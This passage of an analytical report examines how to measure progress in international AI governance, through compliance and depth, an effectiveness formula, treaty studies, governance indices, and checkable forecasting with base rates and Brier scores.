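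Some also argue that domestic law is too easy to undo. President Biden's reporting rule lasted about 15 months before Donald Trump revoked it, and EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules less than eight months after the Commission proposed a delay. Soares reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under its competition rules, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A similar threat could discourage the Commission from fining OpenAI or Anthropic, even if the law stayed the same.

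Treaties are not obviously harder to undo than the EU's AI Act. A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention could leave with three months' notice, while repealing the Act would take a vote of the European Parliament and the support of a large majority of member governments. The EU's 2026 delay to parts of the Act also left the duties on frontier models on schedule. The main difference is that when a state leaves a treaty, the others can object that it has broken with a common arrangement, whereas the EU could postpone its own rules without anyone else's consent.

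The AI Act is therefore better evidence of progress beyond voluntary commitments than of progress on global governance. It binds most of the leading Western developers more firmly than any international text does, and some of its benefits reach people everywhere. EU leaders still want a global AI pact. Uuk reports that they renewed their push for one after the American elections in November, and that Virkkunen is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders.

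## How progress in international governance can be measured

Governments have written many texts on AI and set up several new bodies since 2023. Researchers who study international agreements call such rules and bodies outputs. They distinguish outputs from outcomes, which are the changes in behaviour that follow, and from impact, which is the change in the problem that governments wanted to solve.

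An agreement can set rules that its parties follow and still fail to solve the problem. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its parties complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

| Level | Observable example for AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The Council of Europe's AI convention gets its fifth ratification and enters into force | Whether any ministry or company does anything differently |
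| Outcome | Outsiders test a larger share of new frontier models before release | Whether the tests find dangerous behaviour and the company fixes it |
| Impact | AI agents break into other organisations' systems less often, for a given amount of use | Whether an agreement caused the fall |

Outputs are by far the easiest to observe. Anyone can look up a ratification in a treaty register, but companies hold most of the information on how they test models. To measure impact, a researcher would need a fairly complete record of incidents, including unreported ones, and an estimate of how many would have happened anyway.

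The classification also depends on the goal. The companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit did what they had promised, so the frameworks are an outcome if the goal was to get companies to publish their plans. If the goal was to make companies hold back dangerous models, a framework is only another rule, and the outcome is what the company does when a model reaches a threshold.

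### Compliance and depth

Compliance is the degree to which conduct matches what an agreement requires, and scholars disagree about how well it measures success. Chayes and Chayes thought it could be a fair first approximation of effectiveness, as long as researchers remembered that the two can differ. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that it can be badly misleading.

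They were responding to a group of scholars, including Chayes and Chayes, whom they called the managerial school. These scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The counter-argument runs as follows:

1. Governments choose which agreements to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.
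2. Most of the agreements they choose therefore require only small changes from what they would have done anyway.
3. A government gains little by breaking an undemanding agreement, so it will usually comply even without a threat of punishment.
4. The more an agreement demands, the more a government can gain by cheating while others comply.
5. Good compliance with undemanding agreements is therefore no evidence that governments would keep demanding ones without enforcement.

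The missing variable is depth, or how far an agreement makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras in both make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, which she can't know without checking how hard the pieces were.

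A model of two countries negotiating over tariffs makes the fourth step more precise. Without an agreement, each country would charge a 100% tariff. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still if only the other one cuts. The only punishment for cheating is that both return to high tariffs. A threat to do so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The largest sustainable cut is about 37%, and it requires a threat to end the agreement permanently. With larger cuts, the gain from cheating is too great for this kind of punishment to deter. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is not specific to tariffs.

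The historical evidence mostly fits. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%, about what both already planned. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cuts in barriers. Under the old rules, a country could veto a ruling against itself, but when governments created the World Trade Organization, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

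The Montreal Protocol, the usual example of a successful environmental treaty, may have been shallow at first. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that the protocol mainly codified cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that countries were already willing to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. But governments and companies may have made early cuts in anticipation of the protocol, which weakens the timing as evidence.

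There are also exceptions. Late in the Cold War and just after it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and then to cut their strategic warheads by about 40%, without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist but question how deep these were, since the Soviet political system was collapsing and the Soviet Union might have cut its weapons anyway.

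For AI, the argument matters most where developers compete. The national safety institutes that run joint tests all benefit from using the same methods, so they have little reason to cheat. But a company gains by breaking a promise to hold back a dangerous model if its competitors keep theirs. Good compliance with common testing methods would therefore be weak evidence that companies would keep such a promise.

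Some existing AI agreements are easy to keep for the reason Downs and colleagues describe. The EU can comply with the Council of Europe's convention through its existing AI Act, so the convention has little depth for the EU. Companies' scores on the White House commitments measure compliance but not depth.

### Unclear rules and lack of capacity

The managerial school sees most violations as accidents or misunderstandings. A treaty may be so ambiguous that governments honestly disagree about what it requires, or a government may lack the money, staff or expertise to carry it out. Social and economic changes outside a government's control can also make compliance harder. If these are the usual causes, punishment is a poor remedy. It is expensive, it can damage cooperation on other subjects, and only powerful states can use it effectively. The managerial school instead recommends clearer procedures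 for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

Chayes and Chayes were also more careful about compliance rates than their critics' account suggests. They argued that empirical methods cannot establish whether states generally comply with their agreements. They treated it as a working assumption that states usually do, and considered this more useful than the rival assumption that states break agreements whenever they benefit from doing so. The orchestra story is therefore a weaker objection to their argument, but they also cannot use a good compliance record to show that enforcement is unnecessary.

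Both sides can cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the right tanks, which supports the managerial school's emphasis on transparency. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Transparency and punishment probably worked together, since inspectors could not have detained ships for a violation they couldn't see.

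AI companies fall short both through inability and by choice. The EU commissioner responsible said that some companies did not know what their own agents were doing, and fines alone would not fix that. Many companies also ignored the AI Act's duty to publish a training summary, which carried no fines in its first year. Unclear rules can hardly explain this, because the duty is fairly simple. Four companies also weakened their promises to pause near dangerous thresholds, and unclear rules can't explain that because the companies rewrote the promises themselves.

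Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. For AI, a cheap and reliable way to test models might therefore increase compliance more than a larger fine would. But they argue that governments know much less about how to produce such changes deliberately.

### A formula for effectiveness

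Depth compares an agreement with a world in which it does not exist. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend a formula that adds a comparison with the best result the parties could have achieved together. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, developed this version and applied it to two treaties on air pollution in Europe:

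Effectiveness = (actual result − result without the agreement) ÷ (best joint result − result without the agreement)

The top of the fraction is the improvement the agreement caused, and the bottom is the improvement that was possible. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

In an invented example, governments agree to promote outside testing of frontier models. Experts estimate that outsiders would have tested 40% of the models without the agreement. Outsiders actually test 55%, and the goal is 100%. The score is (55 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 0.25, which means the agreement has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. If it had asked for outside testing of only half the models, the parties would have complied fully and still scored 0.25.

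The 40% is the weakest of the three numbers because it is a guess about a world without the agreement, which nobody can observe. The table varies only that number.

| Share of models tested without the agreement | Improvement from the agreement | Possible improvement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 points | 100 points | 0.55 |
| 20% | 35 points | 80 points | 0.44 |
| 30% | 25 points | 70 points | 0.36 |
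| 40% | 15 points | 60 points | 0.25 |
| 50% | 5 points | 50 points | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0 points | 45 points | 0.00 |
| 60% | −5 points | 40 points | −0.13 |

Two experts who agree on every observable fact could thus give scores of 0.36 and 0.10 because one guesses 30% and the other 50%. A guess of 60% makes the score negative, meaning that the agreement did harm, perhaps because companies stopped inviting some testers once they had met the official requirement. The score also becomes more sensitive to the guess as the guess approaches the actual result. Raising the guess by one percentage point lowers the score by about 0.013 from 40% and about 0.018 from 50%.

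The goal can also be disputed, because some models may not be dangerous enough to justify the cost of outside testing. If the best joint result were 80% instead of 100%, the score in the original example would rise from 0.25 to 0.38 even though companies did nothing differently.

Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, praised the concept but thought its supporters had not worked out how to estimate either the result without an agreement or the best joint result. He had earlier objected to calculating the result without an agreement from a model in which governments follow their own interests without coordinating, which tends to exaggerate the agreement's effect. In the invented example, an analyst who assumed that no company would accept outside testing voluntarily would start from 0% and more than double the score, to 0.55. Young also complained that the formula ignores both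 side effects and benefits such as a better understanding of the problem.

Hovi and colleagues accept some of this criticism, but they reply that the experts who made the actual estimates knew how much cooperation already existed, and that critics need to offer a better method. They also argue that comparisons can still be valid when the guess is inaccurate. Suppose that the share of models tested rises from 55% to 70% over a few years. With a guess of 40%, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and with a guess of 50%, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Two experts who made these different guesses would disagree about the scores but agree that there had been an improvement.

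This defence works only if the error stays about the same, and for AI it might not. Customers or insurers could start to demand outside tests for their own reasons. Suppose outside testing rises from 55% to 65%, while the share that would have happened without the agreement rises from 40% to 60%. An analyst who keeps using 40% will report that the score rose from 0.25 to 0.42. The true score fell to 0.13, because the agreement now accounts for only five of the 65 points.

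Analysts can estimate what would have happened without an agreement in several ways. They can ask panels of experts, simulate governments' decisions, calculate what each country would do if it acted only in its own interest, use statistics to separate the agreement's effect from others, or use the situation before the agreement as a baseline. The last method is probably the easiest to apply to AI but also the most misleading, because some developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the Seoul summit.

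Hovi and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect a range of estimates instead of a single number. For the invented agreement, reporting a score between 0.10 and 0.36 would be more honest than reporting exactly 0.25. To use the formula, people who disagree about an agreement have to say which of the three numbers they dispute, though the uncertainty remains.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

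*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to find out whether treaties work. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects statistically. They then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis to look for an overall pattern.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. They found no such pattern for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Of the four design features they tested for these five subjects, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed the potential to make treaties more effective.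 Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

This supports Downs and colleagues more than the managerial school, but it does not settle their disagreement. Governments decide which treaties include sanctions, just as they decide how demanding treaties are. They may include sanctions mainly where they already want a treaty to work, in which case their motivation would explain some of the apparent effect of sanctions. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that some treaties may show no effect because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. The review is stronger evidence that treaties often fall short than that sanctions would make them work.

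Studies of treaties found the largest effects when they measured from signature, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The researchers suggest that treaties work less through law than through the negotiations, in which governments influence one another's views of acceptable conduct. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change, in which case signing did not cause the change.

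The review also found that treaties tended to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Downs and colleagues likewise suspected that deep agreements usually have few members. Governments in the autonomous weapons talks face the same choice between strong terms and wide membership.

None of this research was about AI treaties, but it is a reason to expect little from the Council of Europe's convention, which concerns human rights and has no sanctions. The pattern on timing is more encouraging, because it suggests that most of any effect would come from signature, without waiting for the missing ratifications. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how the 20 signatories use AI in public services with how similar non-signatories use it. They would still have to rule out that the signatories were already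 more cautious about AI.

The AI Act provides for fines, but it is EU law and not a treaty, so the review's finding on enforcement applies to it only by analogy.

### What AI governance indices count

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed international index of AI governance, covering 135 countries and jurisdictions. More than 160 researchers and reviewers collected evidence for it on 376 laws, policies and other frameworks and 828 government initiatives. Its 38 indicators cover subjects such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. Before any penalty, government policy makes up 60% of the score, general conditions in the country 30%, and the involvement of civil society groups 10%.

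The index mostly measures output. On each of its 17 policy indicators, a country can earn up to 16 points for its frameworks and up to six for initiatives to carry them out. Up to 12 of the 16 points depend on the type of document, and binding law earns more than a guideline. Provisions such as a body to implement the framework and arrangements to monitor the results add at most one point. A government that passes a law and then neglects it can therefore still score well.

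Some parts of the index come closer to measuring outcomes. The initiatives include programmes that governments actually run, although three small ones count as much as three large ones. The index also lowers the scores of 35 countries by 4% to 10% for documented cases in which the government itself used AI unacceptably, such as for social scoring. This deduction measures conduct, but it may favour secretive governments, since researchers can count only the cases that are public.

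The general conditions include the share of electricity from low-carbon sources and a country's ranking for peacefulness. These may affect how well a government can manage AI, but they are not results of AI policy or evidence about it. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not measure whether policies work or how AI affects people's rights.

The index is even less suited to measuring global progress. When Adeleke and colleagues matched their indicators to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, none covered its section on development and international cooperation. A country's score can rise because of a law it passed alone, and the EU's AI Act can count as a national framework for many countries at once. The method also changed so much after the first edition in 2024 that overall scores cannot be compared across editions. Readers can still compare narrower facts, such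 as whether a country has a framework on a given subject and whether it is binding. The evidence for the new edition ends in September 2025, before the laws in California and South Korea took effect.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, tallies the AI laws that legislatures pass. This also measures output, but more crudely, because a law that sets up a study group counts as much as one that lets a regulator fine developers. The EU's 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules would add to the total.

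The AI Index also has data on the other two levels, outcomes and impact. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a survey in which the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025. That is a modest sign of an outcome, although a company can adopt a policy and ignore it, and customers may have asked for one regardless of any law. For impact, the index counts reported AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

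A 55% increase in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that governance is failing. People used AI much more in 2025, and they may have become more likely to report problems. New laws that require companies to report incidents could also raise the count, even if those laws made AI safer. A better measure would divide incidents of a given severity by the amount of use, but it would still not show how many incidents there would have been without the laws.

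Another approach is to study what the agreements contain. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents published between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G20 and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand, and the team used software to find recurring topics in all 13. They identified 157 concepts and grouped them into ten themes, such as areas of use and governance within organisations. Over time, the focus of EU documents moved from ethical principles towards risk management and enforcement.

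This study measures only output, since it has no data on what governments or companies did after the documents appeared. It also gives Europe a lot of weight, because EU bodies wrote eight of the 13 documents. But it helps explain why the best joint result in the effectiveness formula is hard to define. Golpayegani and colleagues found that international bodies often use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" AI, for different values. If governments do not agree on what they want, two analysts could score an agreement differently even with the same data on companies' conduct.

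None of these sources has the numbers needed for the invented example. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised a public repository of test results, which could eventually show what share of their frontier models outsiders had tested, but not what share outsiders would have tested anyway. The signatories could ask independent experts to estimate that second share before the repository opens, so that nobody can choose a flattering comparison after seeing the actual result.

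## How to write a forecast about AI governance that can be checked

Forecasters can make a prediction look correct by deciding afterwards what it meant. To prevent this, careful forecasters publish resolution criteria in advance. These are the written rules, sources and deadline for judging a forecast true or false. Benaich's 2023 forecast of "limited progress" had a one-year deadline but no rules or sources, so he and Chalmers had to decide what it meant when they graded it.

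### Why "limited" fails the clairvoyance test

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, learned in 1951 how differently people read vague forecasts. His office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent meant a probability of about 65%, but the colleagues who had approved the sentence told him they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. He told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*.

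Defining probability phrases helps less than one might expect. David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Many took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could look up the panel's definition.

These studies are about words for probability, while "limited" describes an amount. Benaich also did not say how confident he was in the 2023 forecast, so it was vague about both probability and amount.

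Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to find such problems. A forecast passes if someone who knew every future fact could judge it without asking the forecaster what it meant. Benaich's forecast about an investigation of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI passes, but the governance forecast does not. A clairvoyant in October 2023 would have known that the Council of Europe would open a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024 and that nobody would ratify it for more than a year, but she would still have had to ask Benaich whether such a treaty counted.

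Few forecasts pass the test completely. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asked whether an "AI created song" included one that people wrote and an AI sang, or one that an AI drafted and people rewrote. The reader's own estimates ran from about 80% to 5% depending on the answer, a wider range than the one among Kent's colleagues.

### The State of AI Report's rules and record

The State of AI Report (2026) publishes its grading rules, under which every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The next year's report grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial is a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The rules also forbid editing a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revising a verdict. The governance forecast has no named event or threshold, so it does not meet the first rule.

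From 2018 to 2025 the report made 69 forecasts that its authors have since graded. They counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% if only hits count and 57% with half credit for partials. The governance forecast hardly affects that total, but it matters more among the six policy forecasts made up to 2024. With half credit, all six score 67% and the other five score 60%.

The authors grade themselves, and they advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. Some of the hits deserve it too. In each of these cases, the reason published on the State of AI Report scorecard does not show that the forecast came true as written:

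| Year of forecast | What it required | Evidence for the "hit" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A small model that matches the record of 90.88% on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with a tenth of the parameters | A model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters |
| 2023 | An AI-generated song in the top ten of Billboard's Hot 100 or in Spotify's Top Hits of 2024 | "Heart on My Sleeve", released six months before the forecast, and a song that reached number 27 in Germany |
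| 2023 | A large AI company that acquires a company making chips for running AI models | Reports that Sam Altman was raising money, and cloud companies that were building their own chips |

The first is a partial under the report's own definition, which includes thresholds that were "approached but not crossed". For the third, the scorecard broadens "acquires" to "acquires or builds". It discloses the change, but the rules do not allow it. Grading all three as partials would lower the share of hits from 48% to 43%. A named threshold does not guarantee a strict grade, but it lets an outsider see that a grade was generous, which is not possible when the forecast only says "limited".

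The report defends its hit rate on the grounds that most of its forecasts describe unusual events, and adds that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That standard is fair, and the governance forecast does badly by it. Governments rarely make binding international law on a new subject within a year, so forecasting limited progress came close to predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

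The authors later wrote a better forecast about international politics. In 2025 they predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. AI risks did reach the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the authors could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate, so they scored the forecast as partly correct. None of their nine open forecasts for 2027, one of which reads only "AGI 2027", is about an agreement between governments.

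### The Takshashila Institution's predictions

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian centre for public policy research, also publishes yearly predictions about AI governance. *State of AI Governance, 2024* made 11 predictions for 2025 and marked each with high or moderate confidence. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, judged six of them accurate, four partially accurate and one wrong. That is 73% if partially accurate predictions get half credit, compared with 57% for the State of AI Report. The comparison is weak evidence of skill, because several of Takshashila's predictions were that an existing trend would continue.

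The confidence labels did not separate the safer predictions from the riskier ones. Of the four predictions that the institution published with high confidence, two were accurate, one was partially accurate and one was wrong. Of the seven published with moderate confidence, four were accurate and three were partially accurate. Eleven predictions are too few to prove anything, and because the institution did not attach a probability to "high", nobody can calculate how overconfident it was. The label on the prediction about American chip restrictions on China also changed, from moderate when the institution published it to high when Goswami and colleagues graded it.

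Three of the grades illustrate common drafting problems:

- **"No longer relevant".** The institution predicted that thresholds based on computing power would lose their relevance for regulation. Goswami and colleagues called this partially accurate because President Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule, while the EU kept its threshold. By the time they published, California and South Korea also had laws in force with thresholds of 10^26 operations. "Wrong" would have been at least as defensible, but the prediction did not say how many laws would have to drop their thresholds.
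- **An event joined to a reason.** The institution predicted that American chip restrictions on China would not escalate, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made the newest chips less important. The restrictions did ease, but mainly for diplomatic and economic reasons. The grade of "partially accurate" mixes a correct forecast with a wrong explanation, and separate grades would have told readers more.
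- **A claim about cause.** The institution predicted that EU regulation would lead a few companies to withhold AI products from Europe. Goswami and colleagues marked this accurate and cited Apple and Meta. But neither company's dispute was mainly about the AI Act. A checkable version would say which law has to be the reason, and whose statement settles it.

Goswami and colleagues made 15 predictions for 2026, none about a treaty or other international agreement. The two best-known yearly lists therefore contain little to compare with the 2023 forecast, and forecasting platforms are a better place to look.

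### Treaty questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus combines its users' probability estimates, and Manifold users bet play money. Questions on both sites usually have resolution criteria, but the quality of those criteria varies.

The Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit make* closely resembles Benaich's forecast. 43 people forecast whether the Bletchley summit would bring "concrete and meaningful" promises on safety. The question resolved No, but someone who valued the companies' agreement on testing could have argued for Yes, because "concrete and meaningful" needs about as much interpretation as "limited".

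A month after the summit, Metaculus opened a question with a countable answer, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* (2023). Users predicted how many of those developers would express an intent to follow the G7's code of conduct before 2025. The option for one developer resolved Yes, and the options for four and five resolved No. People could still disagree about what counts as expressing an intent, but they would probably reach similar counts.

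Small changes in wording can change a forecast substantially. Metaculus has two questions about an AI treaty between the United States and China: *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be* signed by the United States and China before a given year, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). In August 2025, Metaculus gave a 26% chance of a signed treaty before 2030 but only a 16% chance that both countries would be party to one. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it.

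New institutions get much higher odds than treaties. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative AI be established before 2030?* (2023) compares the agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established?* is easier to satisfy, since only three G7 countries need to participate. The questions with much lower odds are Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems?* (2021) and a Manifold question about an international moratorium on frontier AI, which excludes voluntary guidelines and requires serious enforcement.

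| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 35% in January 2025 (Metaculus), 26% in August 2025 |
| The US and China are party to such a treaty | Before 2030 | 19% in July 2025 (Metaculus), 16% in August 2025 |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence | Before 2030 | 5% in June 2026 (Metaculus) |
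| An international agency oversees transformative AI | Before 2030 | 50% in December 2024 (Metaculus), 42% in June 2026 |
| A new AI safety organisation includes at least three G7 countries | Before 2029 | 35% to 49% in mid-2026 (Metaculus) |
| The US signs a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | 5% in October 2025 (Metaculus) |
| Governments agree on an enforced moratorium on frontier AI | Before 2034 | 23% (Manifold) |

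The 42% forecast for an oversight agency is hard to reconcile with the 5% forecast for a treaty limiting AI, unless forecasters expect an agency with weak powers or one without the United States or China. They may be reading the phrase "like IAEA" loosely. A question about an agency should therefore specify whether the agency must have the right to inspect companies.

There is less evidence from experts. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop on AI policy with about 20 professional forecasters and subject specialists, but on average only five or six people answered each question. The organisers warned against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

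### An edge case: a joint US-China safety test

The most detailed criteria are in Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026). "Track 1" means official talks between governments. For the question to resolve Yes, the two governments must publish a joint document by 31 December 2027 that commits them to a specific shared test or evaluation framework. Ministers or their direct deputies must endorse it. Two near-identical statements issued within 24 hours of each other also count. The evidence must come from official government websites or, in a dispute, from at least two major news agencies.

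The September 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents shows how the rules work. The answer is No because neither government committed to a shared test. Both governments announced the agreement in writing, but with different emphases, so people could argue about whether the announcements were near-identical, though the answer would be No either way.

A harder case would be a joint statement in which the two countries promised to develop a common test of whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. The answer would probably be No, because a promise to develop a test counts only if the document also gives technical parameters, capability thresholds or a named method. The statement would still be specific about the danger, and many people would call it a breakthrough. The answer would probably also be No if the two countries agreed to accept each other's test results, because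 the criteria exclude mutual recognition of separate standards. The question is precise, but it could miss important cooperation.

The question's probability is much less useful than its criteria. The page showed 25%, even though nobody had traded. The automated system that wrote the question in April 2026 put the chance at 7% in its explanation.

Looser criteria can be just as clear. For a 2025 question about trade between the United States and China, Good Judgment Open (2025) counted any signed agreement or joint statement that both countries publicly acknowledged. Under that rule, the incident channel would count, but the "joint guardrails" of November 2026 would not, because they are known only from American officials. The promise at the Beijing summit in May to start a dialogue on AI might also count, since *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China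 and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, says both leaders agreed to it. A forecaster who wants more than an agreement to talk has to exclude such promises explicitly.

Elaborate criteria can also make a question worse. Manifold's *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments* was to resolve Yes if governments cancelled or rejected at least as many commitments as they made. Under that rule, ten minor new commitments would outweigh the loss of one important commitment. If the summit produced no commitments, the answer would depend on how the most-read mainstream media article portrayed work on extreme risks, and there is no agreed way to identify that article.

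### How long treaties take

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable periods. Forecasters can calculate one for a treaty's entry into force, since treaty registers record the dates, but not for "limited progress", because nobody can count the years in which progress was not limited.

Not counting protocols to existing treaties, the Council of Europe opened 23 conventions for signature from 2000 to 2017, and no others until the AI convention in September 2024. The median time to entry into force was just under three years.

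| Time since opening for signature | Conventions in force | Share of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 4% |
| 2 years | 2 | 9% |
| 3 years | 13 | 57% |
| 5 years | 18 | 78% |

Of the other five, three took longer, including one on access to official documents that took more than eleven years, and two are still not in force. Based on this record, a forecaster would have given the AI convention about a 4% chance of binding anyone within a year of opening. It could not have bound anyone by the time Benaich and Chalmers published their grades, because even with five ratifications on the first day, the waiting period would have lasted until 1 January 2025.

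The table can also help forecast whether the AI convention will be in force by 5 December 2027, 39 months after it opened. It cannot enter into force before April 2027. Of the 23 earlier conventions, 17 were not yet in force at the same age, and eight of those entered into force by 39 months, a base rate of 47%. The true chance is probably lower, because the AI convention has only one of the five ratifications it needs and would have to get the other four by the end of August 2027. The earlier conventions also had different subjects and did not all need the same number of ratifications.

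This base rate applies only to treaties that governments have already written. It doesn't measure how often they agree to write one, which was the larger uncertainty in October 2023.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

Forecasters can raise their hit rate by predicting events that were likely to happen anyway. A forecaster who chose ten events with a 90% base rate could expect nine hits, a better rate than the State of AI Report has had in any year. If forecasters give probabilities, the Brier score makes it possible to correct for this.

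For a single yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 95% to an event that happens scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. Using a base rate of 90% would give a score of (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, so the forecaster's score is better by 0.0075.

| Forecast | Base rate | Gain over the base rate if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
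|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.0075 | 0.0925 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The second forecaster gains 28 times as much from being right, because the base rate was so uninformative. Both forecasters lose more from being wrong than they gain from being right, which discourages overstating confidence.

Forecasters can gain little on a question where nearly everyone agrees. The base rate for a new Council of Europe convention not being in force after one year is 22 out of 23, or 96%. Even someone who was completely certain of that outcome, and right, could beat the base rate's score by only 0.002. When Metaculus' question about the United States and China being party to an AI treaty resolved No for 2025, the community earned 98.2 points on a scale where a coin flip gets zero and a perfect forecast gets 100. It earned only 1.0 on the platform's other scale, which compares forecasters with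 one another, because almost everyone had made the same forecast.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the 2023 governance forecast, because it has no probability.

### A forecast that would pass

The AI convention is a convenient subject for a better forecast, because the treaty itself supplies the threshold.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force |
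| Threshold | Five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, followed by the waiting period in the treaty |
| Deadline | 5 December 2027 |
| Source | The Council of Europe's treaty register |
| Edge cases | A vote in parliament does not count until the state has formally deposited its ratification. If the waiting period is still running at the deadline, the answer is No |
| Probability | 20%, down from a base rate of 47% because four ratifications are missing |

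The 20% is a judgment, and others could reasonably choose a different number. The forecaster scores 0.18 better than the base rate if the convention is not in force by the deadline, and 0.36 worse if it is. People who write a yearly report could grade this forecast themselves without raising much suspicion, since anyone can look up the answer.

A forecast this precise answers a much narrower question. The convention could enter into force and change very little, or it could fail to enter into force in a year when the United States and China agreed on strict joint testing. Forecasters can address this by publishing several such forecasts about different kinds of progress and saying beforehand how many must come true before progress stops being "limited". They can also keep the vague word but name independent judges in advance and let them vote. The question of how the judges will vote would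 pass the clairvoyance test, although "limited" itself would not.

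## The 2023 forecast graded under six different thresholds

Graders can still test the 2023 forecast if they first decide what more than limited progress would have looked like. Each of these six thresholds gives a different answer, and each is sufficient by itself:

1. Governments open a binding treaty on AI for signature.
2. Such a treaty is in force.
3. A standing body on AI that is open to all UN members has met.
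4. The United States and China have both accepted specific written duties.
5. Most frontier developers face compulsory safety duties that a regulator can enforce in at least one major market.
6. Outsiders can verify across borders that developers or governments follow the rules.

Benaich proposed none of these thresholds in October 2023, and anyone who picks one now already knows what verdict it gives. They are therefore more useful for showing how much the verdict depends on the definition than for deciding whether Benaich was right.

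The first period ends on 10 October 2024, when Benaich and Chalmers published their grade, and the second ends a year later. The third lasts almost 14 months, to early December 2026. Each grade covers only what happened or was true during its period. "Yes" means progress was more than limited, which would make the forecast wrong.

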